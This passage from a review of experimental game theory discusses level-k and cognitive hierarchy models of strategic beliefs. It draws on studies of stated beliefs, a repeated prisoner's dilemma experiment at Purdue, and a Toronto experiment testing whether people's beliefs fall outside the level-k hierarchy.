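| Level-2 action | 32.4% | 35.6% |
| Remaining action | 23.4% | 12.0% |

A classic level-2 player would give her opponent's level-2 action a probability of zero. On average, the subjects gave it almost exactly the correct probability. This is weaker evidence against naivety than it seems, because a person with no idea what her opponent will do would give each of the three actions a probability of one third.

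The subjects' most common stated belief gave each action a probability close to one third, as a level-1 player's would. The second most common was near-certainty that the opponent would choose his level-1 action, as a level-2 player would believe. Most of the other beliefs lay between these two. A smaller group split their probability equally between the opponent's level-1 and level-2 actions. A level-3 player who thinks her opponents are at levels 1 and 2 could hold this belief, but so could a level-2 player who thinks half of her opponents may also be at level 2.

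Subjects best responded to their stated beliefs 62.6 percent of the time. They did so more often when they were nearly certain of one action or thought all three about equally likely than when their beliefs lay in between.

Hyndman and colleagues also found that most people's beliefs change level from game to game. In the version published in 2022, they estimate that about 23 percent of subjects apply the same level in all 12 games, and that these subjects expect little sophistication from their opponents. The other 77 percent change levels, although they learn nothing new about their opponents. In the 2013 draft, which estimated the shares at 28.5 and 71.5 percent, the subjects who changed levels stated a level-2 belief nearly half of the time and level-1 and level-3 beliefs about a fifth of the time each. If Ann forecasts a level-1 action in one game and a level-2 action in the next, she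 probably has no settled view of how far other people reason. She may find some opponents' payoffs easier to read than others.

Danz, Fehr and Kübler (2012), in *Information and beliefs in a repeated normal-form game*, had subjects play one game repeatedly. When subjects saw what happened in the previous round, strategic play increased by 15 percent over time and higher-level beliefs by 18 percent. Without this feedback, the increases were only 2 and 6 percentage points, and neither was significant. The levels in subjects' beliefs and actions agreed closely, though less so among people at lower levels. Repeating a single game may give people time to make their beliefs and actions consistent, which a series of 14 unfamiliar games does not.

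### Strategies and beliefs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Gill and Rosokha estimate each person's level from that person's choices and stated beliefs. Their data come from 394 students at Purdue University, who each played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. In each round, if both players defect, each earns 25. If both cooperate, each earns 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player earns 12. After every round there is a 75 percent chance of another, so a repeated game, or supergame, lasts four rounds on average.

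Before each supergame, the students picked one of ten strategies to play it for them. The list included always defecting, always cooperating, copying the opponent's last move (tit-for-tat), and cooperating until the opponent defects, then defecting for good (Grim). In the first and last supergames, they also stated how likely others were to use each strategy. The first time, they did not know they would be asked this until after they had chosen.

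Level 0 in this model picks one of the ten strategies at random, and the higher levels follow as usual. Few people fit level 1 or level 2 exactly, so Gill and Rosokha allow for error. They set a tolerance of 0.113 in the first supergame, which means that a student's strategy must earn at least 88.7 percent of what the best one would earn if her beliefs were right. Her stated beliefs must also earn at least 88.7 percent of what an exact level-1 or level-2 belief would earn under the scoring rule if that belief were true. (Both kinds of payoff run from 0 to 1.)

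If the tolerance is close to zero, almost nobody fits the model, and if it is very large, everybody fits both levels. Gill and Rosokha chose the value that puts the most students at exactly one level, which was 0.118 for the last supergame.

| Which level fits the student's strategy and beliefs | First supergame | Last supergame |
|---|---|---|
| Only level 1 | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Only level 2 | 20.1% | 32.7% |
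| Both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

The "both" group is large because the tolerance is loose. A student who gives one strategy a probability of 40 percent and divides the rest equally still counts as thinking all ten are about equally likely. If a level-1 player might choose that one strategy, the student may also count as level 2. Gill and Rosokha assign each person in this group to a single level by tightening the tolerance until only one level still fits the person's beliefs. The share at level 1 then falls from 41.6 to 28.9 percent between the first and last supergames, and the share at level 2 rises from 27.7 to 37.1 percent. The sizes of these shares depend on the tolerance, but the direction of the change is the same at every tolerance they tried.

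Among students who fitted exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of abstract reasoning were 9 percentage points more likely to fit level 2.

Players' stated beliefs give information about their reasoning that their chosen strategies do not. When mutual cooperation pays 32, always defecting is the best response to level 0, so two students who chose it would have looked like level-1 players from their strategy alone. One was certain that others would also always defect, which fits level 2. The other gave a 50 percent probability to always defecting and 50 percent to a harsher version of tit-for-tat, which fits neither level.

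Even the first student's belief does not show that she thinks others reason less than she does. The best response to someone who always defects is to always defect, so with these payoffs every higher level makes the same choice and expects it from others. Both players always defecting is also a Nash equilibrium. She could therefore be at level 2 or level 10, or she could expect everyone to have reasoned exactly as she has. Gill and Rosokha include no level above 2 because they consider higher levels implausible when there are ten strategies to compare.

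The rise in level 2 is similarly ambiguous. By the last supergame, each student had watched 24 opponents play. A student who had met many defectors could expect defection without considering why they defected, and her belief would still match level 2.

### A test for beliefs outside the hierarchy

Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, look for people who believe their opponent is rational but cannot predict his choice by working upward from simple play. Someone who thinks her opponent reasons further than she does would be in this position. The test compares how much she values two games. Ann picks a row, Ben picks a column, and each cell lists Ann's payoff in dollars first.

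| Larger game | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| **b** | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| **c** | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| **d** | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

| Smaller game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 6 | 12, 3 | 11, 4 |
| **b** | 5, 15 | 13, 8 | 0, 13 |
| **c** | 12, 10 | 8, 9 | 0, 9 |

The argument has four steps.

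1. In the smaller game, A is Ben's best action whatever Ann does. If she is certain that he is rational, she plays c, gets 12 and values the game at exactly $12.
2. In the larger game, a level-1 Ben looks only at his own payoffs. He plays C, which has the highest average and ties for the highest single payoff. At higher levels he plays B or C, because Ann plays only a or b. No level of Ben above 0 plays A or D.
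3. An Ann at level 2 or above who is certain that Ben is rational therefore expects B, C or some mixture of them. If she gives C any chance at all, a earns her at least 12 and possibly 13. If she is certain of B, she can play b and get 14. The larger game is worth more than $12 to her, however much she dislikes risk.
4. Suppose instead that Ann is certain only that Ben is rational. Each of his four actions is a best response to something she might do, so she cannot rule out A, which would leave her with nothing if she played a. If she thinks all four equally likely, a is still her best choice on average but is worth only $9. She would rather play the smaller game.

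A level-k player should therefore prefer the larger game. Halevy and colleagues show that this is still true if she thinks Ben may be choosing at random, as long as she plays c in the smaller game. If she prefers the smaller game instead, her beliefs are outside the hierarchy.

In April 2020, 235 students at the University of Toronto took part in the experiment online. They chose an action in each game, once against an undergraduate and once against an economics PhD student, both of whom had already played. They then decided between playing each game with that action and taking a fixed sum, which rose from C$8 to C$14 in steps of 25 cents. The sum at which they switched measures how much they valued playing the game.

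Halevy and colleagues focus on the 343 choices in which the student played c in the smaller game, since a level-1 player would not play it. Two control games had the same payoffs for the student as the smaller game, but the opponent had no action that was always best. These controls help exclude people who simply like small games.

| Choices included | Number | Smaller game worth at least as much as the larger |
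|---|---|---|
| All with c in the smaller game | 343 | 55.1% |
| Values also consistent with best responses in the control games | 291 | 53.6% |
| Excluding an apparent taste for games with a simple equilibrium | 268 | 48.5% |
| Excluding equal values for all three small games | 213 | 49.8% |
| Smaller game valued at $12 to $12.25, showing confidence that the opponent is rational | 197 | 63.5% |

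These are shares of choices, and most students contributed two. Halevy and colleagues also report shares of people for the 144 students whose choices against both opponents met the conditions. About 40 percent of these students fell outside the hierarchy against both opponents, and 32 percent fitted it against both. Another 12.5 percent fitted it only against the undergraduate, and 16 percent only against the PhD student.

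Of the 144 participants, 52 percent fell outside the hierarchy against the PhD student and 56 percent against the undergraduate. If they fell outside because they thought their opponent reasoned further than they did, one would expect the higher share against the PhD student. The results are therefore better evidence that many people cannot predict a rational opponent than that they think he is cleverer. Students' notes also suggest that predictability matters. Among students who were confident that their opponent was rational and wrote notes on the larger game, 42 percent of those who described his action there as predictable preferred that game, compared with 26 percent of the others.

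The share outside the hierarchy may be somewhat too high. In 29 of the 343 choices, the student valued both games at $12.25, and the steps in the list may have hidden a small preference for the larger one. If all 29 fitted the hierarchy, the share outside it would fall from 55 to 47 percent. The predicted preference can also be weak. A risk-neutral Ann who thinks Ben will play B with probability 13/15 values the larger game at only $12.13, so a small mistake could reverse her ranking.

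A student might also reason less in the larger game than in the smaller one. She could notice that Ben has an action that is always best in the smaller game, yet look only at her own payoffs in the larger game, where he has no such action. She would then be at level 2 in the smaller game and level 1 in the larger, and could prefer the smaller game while still fitting the level-k hierarchy. Halevy and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the model of Alaoui and Penta predicts at least as much reasoning in the larger game if thinking is equally hard in both. That assumption is doubtful, since it is much easier to spot an action that is always best than to work out which action a level-1 Ben would prefer.

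### Holding the belief or acting as if

Choice data alone would have missed most of the choices that fell outside the hierarchy. In the larger game, 81 percent of the 343 choices were a or b, the two actions that the hierarchy allows. Even if every student who played c or d was outside the hierarchy, at least 125 of the 189 choices that fell outside it were a or b. The students who made these choices acted like level-k players but valued the game less than any level-k player above level 1 would.

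The model can predict what people choose in an unfamiliar game with simultaneous moves as long as they act as if they believe that others reason at lower levels. If people write 22.2, the prediction is the same whether they are certain that everyone else is at level 1, have a vague hunch that the average will be about 33, or stopped thinking when they got tired.

The difference matters when something could change their minds. A competitor who has never considered that a chain store might be bluffing can recognise the bluff once someone suggests it, but one who is certain that no store reasons that far cannot. The dynamic cognitive hierarchy assumes that every competitor is certain of this. The rules for surprises and learning within a fixed set of lower levels also depend on players believing that their opponents reason at strictly lower levels. So does Liu and Ziegler's suggestion that experimenters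 can read an estimated distribution of levels as people's beliefs about their opponents rather than as evidence of cognitive limits.

Forecasts of opponents' actions cannot establish that a player believes all her opponents reason at strictly lower levels than she does. In the cognitive hierarchy, level-0 players may do anything, so a level-2 player gives every action some probability, including the one another level-2 player would choose. Her forecast could look the same if she thought some of her opponents were also level 2. In the classic model, she should give that action no probability unless level 1 would choose it too, but an analyst can always attribute a stated 10 percent to error.

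We would learn more by asking Ann to predict Ben's forecast of her choice. If she is a classic level-2 player, she is certain that he thinks she will choose at random. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that he made the same forecast about her as she made about him, she accepts that he may reason as far as she does, whatever she then chooses. Second movers in Wang's centipede experiment made forecasts of this kind, but the purpose was to study what they concluded about a first mover's rationality, not her level. The most direct evidence so far is the questionnaire from Koriyama and Ozkes's voting experiment, where nearly everyone reported having considered that others might reason as far as they did, but the question itself may have suggested the idea.
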